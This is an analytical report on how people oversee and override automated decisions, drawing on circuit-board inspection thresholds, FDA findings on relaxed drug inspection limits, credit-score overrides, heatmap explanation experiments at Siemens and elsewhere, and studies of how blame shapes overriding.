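Real defects aren't normally distributed. Blake considers optical inspection effective for gross flaws but inadequate for slightly narrowed lines or gaps on a board. A wider limit will mostly let through these slight defects. He adds that machines typically need a minimum width set well below the actual width on the board, which can conflict with the customer's specification. The limit may therefore be looser than the customer wants even when it is first set.

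### When loosening reduces escapes

The table leaves out the operators' own mistakes. If we again assume that they dismiss 10% of the flags on defective boards at the first setting, about 6 defective boards escape in all. If they dismiss only 3% at the second setting, where fewer of the flags are false, about 4 escape, because the machine misses almost 3 and the operators dismiss between 1 and 2. Neither rate comes from a factory. The second setting also reduces the number of boards the operators have to check from 348 to 147.

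At the third setting, the machine misses 10 defective boards, so even perfect operators could not reduce escapes below 10. Moderate loosening can therefore help a line whose operators are overloaded, but further loosening can undo the gain.

The gain depends on how much more careful the operators become. If they still dismissed 10% of correct flags at the second setting, escapes would rise from about 6 to about 7. Escapes would fall only if operators dismissed less than about 7% of correct flags.

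One experiment suggests that people may not adjust enough. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 participants did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. They fell furthest short of the best possible use of the aid when it was most reliable and when the task was hardest, apparently because they did not rely on a better aid as much as they should have. However, each participant's aid had only one level of reliability, so the study did not observe anyone moving from a worse aid to a better one.

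Loosening the threshold can hurt the machine's reputation even when fewer defective boards ship. At the first setting, six defective boards escaped, and the machine had flagged about five of them, so most of the recorded escapes look like operator errors. At the second setting, only four escaped, but the machine had missed nearly three of them, up from about one.

### How factories widen limits

Makers of inspection equipment treat adjusting thresholds as normal work. GÖPEL electronic's *Reliable failure detection and economical use of AOI*, a product page, calls the choice of tolerances a balancing act between false rejects and undetected errors. When a user changes a limit, the company's software immediately shows the effect on the whole board and on a stored collection of passed and failed samples. If that collection contains few borderline defects, a limit that is too wide will look safe.

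Authorised operators can also change test parameters at the verification station. In an example from GÖPEL electronic, a component from a second supplier causes a series of false rejects. After someone adjusts the parameters, the software re-examines the stored failure entries and clears the false ones, and nobody has to recheck the boards. One adjustment can reverse many past rejections as well as affect every later board.

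A change of supplier can cause false alarms in pharmaceutical inspection too. According to Bioprocess Online (2025), vials of the same nominal type from different factories can differ slightly in the curve of the neck or the thickness of the glass. Human inspectors can't see the difference, but sensitive cameras detect it and reject good vials. A wider limit would prevent these false alarms but could hide real flaws in the same area. Setting up the machine separately for each source of vials would avoid that risk.

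The best-documented cases of loose limits come from drug manufacturing, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes many of its findings. Most concern batch limits, which cap the share of units that inspectors may reject before the plant must investigate or reject the whole batch. A plant that raises a batch limit still removes the defective units it catches, but it accepts worse batches, in which inspectors have probably missed more defective units.

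The FDA's warning letter *Amneal Pharmaceuticals, LLC* (2025) describes such a change at a drugmaker that sold ropivacaine, an anaesthetic, in plastic infusion bags that shed white fibres. Amneal rejected several batches of a sterile drug in late 2022 and early 2023 but kept using the bags. It also relaxed its limits for major defects and total rejects because so many bags from the supplier were contaminated. The FDA redacted the percentages but called the limits "significantly relaxed". In 2024, two batches exceeded the firm's acceptance criteria, and Amneal released them after another visual inspection and a risk assessment that the FDA found inadequate.

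Amneal recalled two lots in April 2025, after FDA investigators found the problem in March. The recall notice (Amneal, 2025) described the contaminant as an inert fibre from the bag. The recall was Class I, the most serious category, although HealthExec's *FDA issues Class I recall on dangerous infusion bags* reported no injuries. Inspectors were finding real fibres, not raising false alarms, and the firm changed its limits to accommodate poor bags. The warning letter does not attribute the inspections to a machine.

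*Hospira Inc* (2017) is an FDA warning letter about a plant in McPherson, Kansas. Under the plant's procedures for semi-automated and fully automated inspection, operators were to ignore or discount the established defect limits whenever the manufacturing process or the inspection program changed. The FDA pointed to many complaints about particles in the plant's injectable drugs and concluded that the lack of limits may have led the plant to release products it would otherwise have held back.

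For one semi-automated line, the procedure also allowed staff to reinspect rejected vials and return them to the good ones. Staff did not have to count these vials or record how the second result differed from the first. The plant could thus override single rejections and suspend its limits without keeping the records needed to calculate how many defects got through.

FDA's *Hospira Inc* (2018) records that the agency finished evaluating the company's corrective actions in June 2018. Investigators returned the next month, and FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2018) lists their findings, which are not a final ruling. They found that nothing prevented the plant from changing its in-process limits or capped the size of a change, and that the plant did not monitor long-term drift when it set new limits.

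Drift can loosen a limit in steps that each look reasonable. A plant might set its limit each year at one and a half times the previous year's average reject rate. If the average is 2%, the limit is 3%. The average then rises to 2.8% without triggering an investigation, and the next limit is 4.2%. A batch with 4% rejects would have triggered an investigation in the first year but not in the second.

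A plant can also loosen its inspection without changing a numerical limit. *FDA criticizes Manual Visual Inspection* describes a manufacturer in India that moved one type of particle from the "critical" category to "major" without scientific justification. FDA investigators found that a Catalent plant in Indiana had limits only for broad categories of defect, so one type, such as hair, could become much more common without exceeding the limit for its category (FDA, 2025). The plant's automated system made this harder to notice because it sorted defects only into "cosmetic" and "particulate".

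Food plants may have less freedom to change a setting quietly. Under FSIS (2020), guidance from the US agency that inspects meat and poultry, a plant that considers foreign material reasonably likely must write a critical limit into its safety plan, such as a working metal detector calibrated to a specific standard. According to FSIS's *Presence of Foreign Material in Meat or Poultry Products*, a calibrated detector that rejects contaminated packages is working as designed, and the plant should look for the source of the metal.

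### Whether anyone notices

An operator may have no idea that someone has changed a limit, or that a machine has deteriorated because of a dirty lens. From the smartphone-screen experiment, Tan and colleagues estimated how far an aid's reliability had to fall before half of the participants reported it:

| Screens checked | Aid initially right 75% of the time | Aid initially right 90% of the time |
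|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

People detected smaller declines the longer they watched. But from 80 screens on, the aid that had started out better had to decline clearly more before they reported it. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record leads people to treat the first new errors as bad luck. The many unfounded reports about the 75% aid make its figures look better than they should.

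A verification operator has a harder task than the participants, who checked every verdict, because he sees only flags. When an engineer loosens the threshold in the example from the first setting to the second, the share of his flags that are real defects rises from 14% to 32%, so the machine seems to him to be improving even though it is missing more defects.

Customer complaints are also a weak signal. Loosening the threshold raises the machine's average number of misses from about 1 to almost 3 per 10,000 boards, but even at the old setting, about 8% of 10,000-board runs would have three or more misses by chance.

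Food plants can check their metal detectors more directly, by passing a known piece of metal through them. Under the US Department of Agriculture's *QAD 609 Metal Detection* procedure, an inspector puts a test strip in the middle of a shipping container of packed product. If the alarm fails to sound, the inspector repeats the test nine times, and one more failure means the detector is not working properly. The plant must then hold everything it has produced since the last successful check. A circuit-board line could run known defective boards through its machine in the same way, but the defects would need to be borderline, because even a badly loosened machine would catch a missing component.

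### Low-side overrides as a hidden lower cut-off

A lender can loosen its cut-off without changing the official number. In the earlier example, the lender has a cut-off of 640, and 700 applicants pass while 300 fail. Suppose 100 of those who fail score between 620 and 639. If loan officers approve 90 of these 100, the real cut-off is close to 620, though management never decided to accept the additional risk.

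If loan officers knew things that the score left out, the borrowers they approved below the cut-off should default less often than others with the same scores. If the score predicts a 12% default rate for these borrowers and 12% of them default, the officers selected no better than a lower cut-off would have. This comparison is rough when the lender has made few loans below the cut-off, because the prediction is then based on little data.

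Lenders can also wrongly blame the score for defaults on these loans. If all 700 applicants above the cut-off get loans and 4% default, the lender has 28 defaults. The 90 overrides add about 11, raising the default rate across all loans to 4.9%. If a report doesn't separate the overrides, the score seems to have become less accurate, although the additional borrowers scored below the cut-off. Management might respond by raising the cut-off to 660. Officers would then see more refusals that seem wrong to them, and could override more often.

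A wider tolerance in inspection applies to every board, but a credit cut-off that exists only through overrides depends on which officer handles the application.

### A second classifier

Pfab and Rothering describe reducing false alarms by keeping the inspection machine's threshold the same and having a second model clear some of the flags. The second model can use combinations of measurements that the original limits don't account for. For example, a shifted component might be harmless when its solder joints have a normal shape but a defect when they don't. If the extra information is useful, the two systems together separate good boards from bad ones better than the first did alone. Like the operator, though, the second model can't catch a defect that the first machine passed.

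A model that clears false alarms should be compared with simply loosening the threshold. Pfab and Rothering asked for a model that clears at least 40% of false alarms and at most 1% of real defects. In the 10,000-board example, loosening the threshold enough to remove 40% of the false alarms would lose about 1.3% of the real flags. A model that only just met the requirement would therefore be barely better than a looser threshold, at least on a machine like this one. A model that cleared two-thirds of the false alarms with the same 1% loss would have a larger advantage, since loosening the threshold that far would lose about 3.4% of the real flags.

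Siemens, the vendor, reports that a second classifier at its own Rastatt plant raised the share of boards passing inspection the first time by 42%. The share was 60% before, so the increase must be relative, and the new share would be about 85%. Flags would fall from 4,000 to about 1,480 per 10,000 boards. If every board the classifier cleared was good, it removed about 65% of the false alarms, but more than nine in ten of the remaining flags would still be false.

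The case study gives no figure for the real defects that the model cleared. Rastatt had about 100 real faults among the flags on 10,000 boards, so the model would miss one fault if it cleared 1% of them and ten if it cleared 10%. Siemens claims that the model is consistently more accurate than the operator, but doesn't explain how it established which verdicts were right. The model was also trained partly on operators' verdicts. If tired operators approved faulty boards, as Morlock believes, some of the training examples labelled as false alarms were real defects.

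## When the operator cannot see the machine's reasons

A new threshold or a second classifier changes which boards the operator receives, but he still has to judge every board that is flagged. Suppose his screen shows a board with 500 components and a quality score of 62 out of 100, on a machine that treats any score below 90 as a sign of a defect. He inspects the board and finds nothing wrong. He may have missed a component of the wrong type, or a speck of dust may have lowered the score. The score is 62 in either case, and it doesn't include a reason he could check against the board.

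Older inspection machines cause less trouble, because the software can identify the resistor that exceeded its limit and the operator can look at it. A points-based credit score is similarly open, because the lender can list the points each answer earned. Models that learn their own criteria from examples are harder to understand, and may contain millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers call such a model a black box, because people can't follow how it gets from a photograph or an application to a score.

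Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, argue that workers who can't check a prediction against their own knowledge can't correct it, so their expertise goes unused. Explainable AI methods give people information they can check. The law may entitle a refused borrower to reasons, but operators and loan officers need reasons earlier, while they can still override the decision.

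### How software produces an explanation

The usual explanation for a decision about a photograph is a heatmap, a coloured layer over the picture that marks the areas with the most influence on the result. The simplest way to make one is occlusion. Software covers one patch of the picture with a grey square, runs the model again and records how much the output changes, then moves the square and repeats. Covering bare board changes almost nothing, but covering a crooked component may raise the quality score sharply, so the software colours that patch red. Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, uses the signals inside the neural network to calculate how strongly each region of the picture pushed the result toward "defective".

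For a loan application, the explanation is usually a list of influential factors. A scorecard makes this easy. The applicant in the earlier example scored 628 against a cut-off of 640. Suppose that the average applicant scores 670, that her debts cost her 55 points compared with the average, and that her repayment record earns her 13 extra. The three figures add up to her score:

670 − 55 + 13 = 628

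The loan officer knows that the applicant has just paid off a large debt. He can also see from the list that her debts lowered her score by far more than the 12 points she is short, so the outdated entry could well have decided the case. If he saw only the score, he would know that the file was out of date but not how much that mattered.

Complex models are harder to explain because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose a model predicts a 5% chance of default for a typical applicant, 9% if she has high debts, 7% if she has just changed jobs, and 17% if both are true. High debts add 4 percentage points if counted first and 10 if counted after the new job. SHAP, a method based on game theory, averages the two and attributes 7 points to the debts. It attributes 5 points to the new job in the same way, so the two factors account for the full 12-point difference. With more factors,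 SHAP averages over every possible order. Senoner and colleagues also describe LIME, which fits a simple model to the black-box model's predictions for cases similar to the one being explained.

These methods explain the model's output, which may still be wrong. An operator can check a highlighted solder joint by looking at it, usually within seconds. A loan officer can find out whether a listed debt still exists, but he cannot tell from the file whether a debt of that size should lower the score by 55 points.

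### Heatmaps at a Siemens factory

In the summer of 2021, Senoner and colleagues tested heatmaps in a randomised experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The 56 participants were the entire available workforce of one shift. The researchers excluded six who ran out of time, one who approved every board and one who performed far worse than the rest. The remaining 48 had worked for an average of nearly 14 years. Each had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board, to approve or reject the same 200 photographs of circuit boards, 172 of them good and 28 defective. This produced 9,600 assessments in total.

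The model had learned only from photographs of good boards. It scored each new board from 0 to 100 by how closely the board resembled those photographs. Every worker saw this score next to the new board's photograph and a reference picture of a good board. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how often it did. They randomly chose which workers would also see a heatmap, which coloured the areas that differed most from good boards in yellow, orange or red and the rest in blue. In the final sample, 26 workers had heatmaps and 22 had only the score.

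The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. It gives the 28 defective boards as much total weight as the 172 good ones.

| | Machine alone | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards detected | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
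| Correct predictions followed | – | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Errors per 200 boards (calculated) | 5 | about 13 | about 3 |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Participants typically took about five seconds per board with or without them.

The break-even formula shows why experienced workers with only a score did worse than the machine they were checking. The machine was right about 195 of the 200 boards, or 97.5%. These workers corrected about four of its five errors, but they also overrode 6.5% of its correct predictions, which added nearly 13 new errors. To break even, they could have overridden at most 2.2%. The heatmap group corrected almost all of the five errors and overrode only 1.4% of the correct predictions, which added fewer than three errors. Its break-even limit was 2.5%.

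The formula needs raw accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, and balanced accuracy is only a substitute. Using the machine's balanced accuracy of 95.6% instead would move the limits to about 4.0% and 4.5% but would not change the conclusion about either group.

Senoner and colleagues write in both the preprint and the published article that workers with only the score were "3.6 times more likely" to overrule a correct prediction. By their averages of 6.5% and 1.4%, these workers did so about 4.6 times as often. The two figures agree if "3.6 times more" means an increase of 3.6 times the lower rate. The researchers follow the same convention in their other comparisons of this kind, which they give as percentage increases.

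The averages can also be used to estimate how often workers dismiss a correct flag, which factories seldom measure. The machine flagged 26 of the 28 defective boards. Workers who saw only the score rejected about 23 of the 28 on average, including between one and two that the machine had missed, so they must have approved 17% to 19% of the defective boards that it had flagged. The same calculation for the heatmap group gives about 7%. At these rates, workers checking the 49 correctly flagged boards in the earlier example would approve eight or nine without heatmaps and three or four with them.

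False alarms in the experiment can hardly explain the dismissals, because only 3 of the machine's 29 flags were false. The workers may have already distrusted flags from their work on the production line. Or they may have looked for the defect, failed to find it, and trusted what they saw over the number.

Of the 26 workers with heatmaps, 19 had a higher balanced accuracy than the machine. But as a group they detected practically the same share of defects as the machine, and nearly all of their advantage came from rejecting fewer good boards. If a missed defect costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the machine's two missed defects and three false alarms cost 103 units, compared with about 99 for the heatmap group's errors and about 260 for the score-only group's. A factory with those costs would gain a great deal by giving heatmaps to workers who already check the machine, but very little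 by adding workers with heatmaps to a machine that could run without them.

Everyone saw the same five machine errors, so the 86.4% and 96.9% for wrong predictions describe only how people handled those five photographs. Defects appeared on 14% of boards, much more often than on a normal line, and the workers saw all the boards, not just the flagged ones. One of the researchers received funding from Siemens, although the team reports that funders had no control over the work.

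The experiment also can't show whether the heatmap helped workers because it explained the score or because it showed them where to look. A plain arrow pointing to the suspected defect might have worked just as well. For an operator with ten seconds per board, most of the benefit of an explanation may come from help in finding the defect.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the task online with people who had no factory experience. Among the 288 who received the model's scores, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 87.6%, and the share of wrong predictions that people overruled rose from 65.8% to 79.1%. Another 142 people worked without the model and reached 72.4%. Even with heatmaps, the novices did worse than the model alone. They overrode 4.8% of its correct predictions, more than twice the share that would have let them match its accuracy.

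Heatmaps may also fail to help people catch a machine's mistakes. In a parallel experiment with 113 US radiologists looking for lung lesions, those with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without.

### Highlights in the wrong place

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated quality control in a chocolate factory to examine what happens when a highlight marks the wrong spot. In the first of two experiments, 30 volunteers from a university participant pool looked at pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars. They had five seconds to decide whether one of the bars had a small fault, such as an air bubble, a scratch or a hair.

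Before each picture, a message told the participants whether the machine had classified the chocolate as faulty. In one block of 90 pictures they received only this message. In another block, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the machine reported one. No real model was involved. The researchers chose the messages and placed the boxes themselves, so they could control how often each kind of mistake occurred:

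| Machine's message | Actual state | Position of the red box | Pictures per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Faulty | On the fault | 42 |
| Okay | Intact | No box | 21 |
| Faulty | Faulty | On an intact bar | 9 |
| Okay | Faulty | No box | 9 |
| Faulty | Intact | On an intact bar | 9 |

Across all the pictures in the first experiment, the boxes reduced participants' error rate from 14.3% to 8.7% and their average response time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds. The machine's message was wrong for 18 of the 90 pictures, or 20%, so people were more accurate than the machine even without boxes. The Siemens workers who saw only the score could not improve on their machine, but it was much more accurate.

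The effect on errors depended heavily on whether the machine and the box were right. When the machine correctly reported a fault, boxes helped if they marked it and did harm if they surrounded an intact bar. Eye tracking suggested that the harm arose because participants with boxes spent less time searching the rest of the mould, and so looked at the real fault less often. Participants differed widely in how they searched.

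On a production line, a misplaced highlight would make a correct flag look like a false alarm. The operator checks the marked joint, finds it sound and dismisses the flag, missing the defect a few centimetres away. If he had been told only that the board was defective, he might have searched all of it. He may also count the correct flag as another mistake by the machine.

Whether highlights reduce errors overall therefore depends on how often they are misplaced. Suppose well-placed highlights prevent 6 errors per 100 flags and misplaced ones cause 30. Highlights would then help only if fewer than one in six were misplaced. The real figures will differ between factories, but a plant could measure its own by running boards with known defects through the machine and checking where the highlights fall.

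Making the highlights more reliable can also make their errors more misleading. Müller and colleagues discuss three decades of research on visual cues, much of it from medical imaging, baggage screening and the military. In that research, cues that were very reliable or easy to see helped people most when correct, but also tended to mislead them most when wrong. An operator whose heatmap has almost always been right has little reason to look anywhere else.

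The large gain at Siemens is not typical of the wider research. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a systematic review of 68 user studies of heatmaps for image classifiers, found that heatmaps can improve people's performance but quite commonly had no effect or even harmed it. Benefits were less common in tasks where people had to judge the image, as quality inspectors do, than in tasks where they had to judge the AI.

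### Whether a heatmap shows what the model used

A heatmap can also mark a real defect without showing what drove the model's decision. Suppose one camera took most of the training photographs of defective boards and left a shadow along the edge of each image. The model may have learned to react to the shadow. A heatmap that marked a damaged joint would look convincing, and nobody would discover the problem until the model started rejecting good boards with the same shadow. Researchers call a heatmap faithful if the areas it marks are the ones that drive the model's output.

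Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, measured faithfulness for models that classify defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips. They used a public collection of about 173,000 labelled wafer maps, each showing which chips on a wafer were defective. Other researchers had often judged the heatmaps they published for such models by whether the heatmaps looked right.

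Their main measure was a deletion test. Software erases the pixels that the heatmap ranks as most important, then the next most important, and so on, and tracks the model's confidence in its original answer. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence collapses early. If *p*(*x*) is the model's confidence after the software has erased a share *x* of the picture, the test result is the area under the curve:

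deletion score = ∫₀¹ *p*(*x*) d*x*

A low score is good. If confidence stays near 1 until almost all the pixels are gone, the score is close to 1 and the heatmap has marked the wrong pixels.

| Model and explanation method | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Small vision transformer with Attention Rollout | 0.211 |
| Three other models with Grad-CAM | 0.432 to 0.525 |
| Any of the four models with RISE | about 0.1 |

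A vision transformer is a neural network that divides a picture into patches and calculates how much each patch should draw on the others. Attention Rollout builds its heatmap from those calculations, and Jia and colleagues attribute its better score to the method's close fit with the model. RISE hides random parts of the picture many times and records which parts must be visible for the model's confidence to hold, without using the model's internal calculations. It gave the most faithful heatmaps in this test, and Jia and colleagues treat it as a reference for checking the other methods offline.

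The transformer classified wafers less accurately than the other models, so a plant that picked the most accurate model would not have got the most faithful heatmap, even with the explanation method suited to that model. The models' ranking for faithfulness also reversed when Jia and colleagues filled the erased areas with a blurred version of the picture instead of zeros. A supplier's claim that a heatmap is faithful therefore applies to one model, one explanation method and one way of testing them.

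Nobody looked at the heatmaps in these tests, so the tests don't show whether more faithful heatmaps lead to better overrides. Faithfulness should help most when the machine is wrong. If dust caused the flag and the heatmap marks the dust, the operator can dismiss the flag with good reason. An unfaithful heatmap might mark a slightly uneven joint nearby and lead the operator to reject a good board. When the machine is right, the operator mainly needs the heatmap to mark the defect, whether or not the model relied on exactly those pixels.

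### Contradictions in the reasons for a loan decision

A loan officer cannot look for a future default in a photograph, so an explanation has to help him in some other way. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, studied this in a field experiment where human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale, which gave four conditions.

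Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the gain varied between conditions. Disagreement had a sizable effect on this gain. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. ASU News introduces the study as showing the benefits of pushing back against the machine, which is a broader claim than Lu's.

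Wang and colleagues found that when evaluators reasoned differently from the algorithm, they disagreed with it more often, but the joint decisions were no better. Disagreement was more useful when the algorithm's own reasons contradicted each other. These contradictions made evaluators more likely to disagree and helped them do so at the right time.

Suppose an algorithm recommends refusing an applicant, but its main reasons include a long record of punctual repayment and a stable income. An evaluator who sees those reasons can tell that something doesn't fit and look more closely, while one who sees only the recommendation has no particular reason to question it.

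Contradictions in an algorithm's reasons can help an evaluator even if he judges contradictory cases no better than others. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 applications, the algorithm's reasons conflict in 100, and it decides only 60 of those correctly. It decides 97% of the other 900 correctly, which leaves 27 errors. In both groups, the evaluator overrides half of the wrong decisions and a fifth of the right ones. Among the 100 contradictory cases, he corrects 20 errors and adds 12, so the total falls from 40 to 32. Among the other 900, he corrects about 13 and adds about 175, so the total rises from 27 to about 188. If he can identify the contradictory cases from the algorithm's rationale, he can limit his overrides to that group.

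Lu says that in the experiment, showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale did not substantially increase how often they disagreed with it, but made their overrides more selective and more effective. At Siemens, by contrast, heatmaps made workers override much less often, because most of their overrides had been mistakes.

Lu also says the evaluators reduced wrong rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. He gives no figures in the interview and doesn't explain how the researchers knew which refused applicants would have repaid. Lenders normally can't find this out.

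An apparent contradiction doesn't prove that the algorithm is wrong. A high income might rightly count against an applicant who has also applied for five other loans this month, if that combination often precedes fraud. A list that shows the factors one at a time would make the refusal look absurd. In the earlier SHAP example, the list would attribute 7 points to the debts and 5 to the new job without showing that the two together were much worse than their separate effects. An evaluator who treated every odd-looking list as an error would override some decisions in which the model had combined the facts well.

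### Explanations and the information to check them

An explanation is of limited use to an evaluator who has only the information the model used. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, tested this in a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators received, whether evaluators worked with the machine, and whether the machine explained its predictions.

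Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only a large amount of information or only the explanations. When they had both, they significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine's decisions alone. Lu and Zhang conclude that the combination prompted evaluators to actively rethink cases. Evaluators connected newly available details with others they had overlooked, which sometimes led them to correct the machine's mistakes.

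An explanation might show that irregular income counted heavily against an applicant. An evaluator with a thin file can only accept this or reject it on instinct, but a fuller file may show that the applicant does seasonal farm work and has repaid earlier loans after each harvest. The explanation helps the evaluator choose which facts to check, and the fuller file gives him grounds for an informational override instead of an intuitional one. The Siemens workers with heatmaps also had both kinds of help, because the heatmap showed them where to look and they could compare the photograph with a picture of a good board.

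A lender can reduce its default rate by refusing more people, so a lower rate is weak evidence of better judgment. But Lu and Zhang also report that evaluators' rethinking made predictions more accurate and narrowed gender gaps, which a general increase in refusals would not explain. Their result sets a stricter condition than that of Wang and colleagues, because it implies that a lender should expect little benefit from adding explanations to a sparse file. Lu and Zhang worked on both experiments, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. Microloan evaluators may also gain more from extra information than officers at a bank whose applicants have long credit histories.

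## How blame and pay shape the decision to override

Explanations help an operator or a loan officer judge whether the machine is wrong, but his decision also depends on the consequences he would face for a mistake. A loan officer may refuse an applicant below the cut-off even though he thinks she will probably repay, because his manager would hold a default against him but would never hear about a good customer who went elsewhere.

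### The four outcomes

A person can follow or overrule an automated decision, and be right or wrong either way. The table gives three workers invented penalties for these four outcomes. All three know exactly how likely the machine is to be wrong in each case, and each tries to keep his expected penalty low.

| Outcome | Even blame | More blame for overruling | More blame for following |
|---|---|---|---|
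| Follows, and is right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows, and is wrong | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Overrules, and is right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrules, and is wrong | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Overrules if the machine's chance of being wrong is above | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Let *q* be the chance that the machine is wrong in a particular case, *F* the penalty for following a wrong decision and *V* the penalty for overruling a right one. Following costs the worker *q*·*F* on average, and overruling costs him (1 − *q*)·*V*. He therefore overrules when:

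*q* > *V*/(*F* + *V*)

Suppose the machine has a 40% chance of being wrong in each of 100 cases and a 60% chance in each of another 100. The worker who is blamed equally for both kinds of error follows it in the first group and overrules it in the second, and makes about 80 errors. The second worker always follows it, the third always overrules it, and each makes about 100 errors. Judging by their records, the second would seem to trust the machine too much and the third too little, yet all three have the same opinion of it.

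Unequal blame causes problems only when it is out of proportion to the firm's costs. At the earlier 50-to-1 cost ratio, an operator has the right incentive if the manager blames him 50 times as severely for an escape as for a wrong rejection.

If managers blame an inspector for missed defects but not for scrap, he has no reason to dismiss a flag when he has any doubt. In the earlier example, where the flags included 299 false alarms and 49 real defects, he might confirm all 348. He would miss none of the flagged defects, but the plant would repair or scrap 299 good boards and pay for a review that never changes the machine's decision.

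Other managers may complain whenever an inspector holds up the line. Suppose he gets one unit of blame for each flag he confirms, whether or not the defect is real. He gets 50 units for an escape if his managers trace it back to him, but they trace only one in ten. That averages 5 units per escape, so he dismisses any flag with less than a 20% chance of being real. At the 50-to-1 cost ratio, the plant would want him to dismiss only flags with less than about a 2% chance. An average flag in the example has a 14% chance of being real, so he lets the board through when he can't tell from the picture whether the defect is real.

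If a loan officer's manager counts defaults but not lost customers, the officer makes too few low-side overrides and too many high-side ones. Approving an applicant below the cut-off can only hurt him, and refusing one above it can only protect him. At the earlier ten-to-one cost ratio, the lender gains from refusing an applicant only when her risk of default is above about 9%, but the officer might refuse her at 3%. This may happen without the manager intending it, because the lender's records show only the defaults.

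### When the recommendation becomes the default

A default may also count more heavily against a loan officer if he overruled the score to approve the loan. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this situation mathematically. In the model, an algorithm recommends a safe or a risky action to a person who has some information of his own. The paper's main examples are judges and doctors. In lending, the safe action would be to refuse the loan and the risky one to approve it.

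In the model, the person deciding bears the same losses as the institution, plus an extra penalty for mistakes made against the recommendation. This makes the recommended action the default, and departing from it is risky for him even when it would be right for the lender.

Let *R* and *A* again be the costs of a wrong rejection and a wrong acceptance, and *B* the extra penalty. The lender wants the officer to approve an applicant if her risk of default, on the best estimate he can make from everything he knows, is below *R*/(*R* + *A*). His own limit depends on the recommendation:

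- if the algorithm recommends refusal, *R*/(*R* + *A* + *B*)
- if the algorithm recommends approval, (*R* + *B*)/(*R* + *A* + *B*)

If *R* is 1, *A* is 10 and *B* is 4, the lender's limit is about 9%. The officer's limit is just under 7% when the algorithm recommends refusal and 33% when it recommends approval. He therefore refuses an applicant below the cut-off with an 8% risk, although 100 such loans would earn the lender 92 units and lose it 80. He approves an applicant above the cut-off with a 20% risk, although 100 such loans would earn the lender 80 units and lose it 200.

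McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when the extra penalty increases, people follow recommendations at least as often as before, and the institution's expected losses stay the same or rise. The losses arise because people stop acting on information the algorithm lacks, which in lending would include soft information. The penalty doesn't affect someone who is certain of the right answer, but it can matter a great deal when an error is likely whatever the person decides. In some settings, people would decide better without a recommendation, so McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation when the right answer is uncertain.

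The extra penalty may come from the employer, for instance if overrides trigger audits. At the bank studied in *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018), loan officers had to justify any departure from bank-wide practice, and risk managers closely monitored local overrides. The penalty may also come from the person himself. McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, has the same effect if he measures his results against the recommended action.

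In lending, the extra penalty probably falls mainly on low-side overrides, since only they leave a repayment record. The model therefore predicts that officers will defer to the score mostly when it recommends refusal. McLaughlin and Spiess assume the extra penalty and present no data on its size.

### Experiments on blame

The legal scholar Surden argues that judges have good reason not to overrule a risk score. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high score and the defendant commits a crime, critics can cite the recorded score. A judge who follows the score can cite it as justification.

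*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested this concern in two preregistered survey experiments. In the first, about 2,800 people in the United States read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In the others, the judge either followed or overruled advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

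Respondents blamed the judge slightly more when an algorithm had given advice than when the judge had decided alone. Blame rose by about 9% of the scale if the judge had followed the algorithm and about 6% if the judge had overruled it, but the difference between these increases was not significant. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person also made no significant difference. Respondents also blamed the algorithm for bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. The advice had no effect on whether they would vote for the judge.

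The second experiment, with 1,423 people, compared a judge who decided alone with one who followed or overruled an algorithm. On average, the differences in blame were not significant, but the expected pattern appeared among some respondents. When the judge had overruled the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than those with the least. Only the most trusting, a minority of the sample, blamed this judge more than one who had decided alone.

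Some respondents blamed the judge for agreeing with the algorithm, because they thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment. Ozer and colleagues caution that this result is not very robust.

On average, the public penalized following and overruling the algorithm about equally, but judges may expect otherwise. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges expect part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation. Judges who expect this will defer to the algorithm just as much whether or not they are right about the blame.

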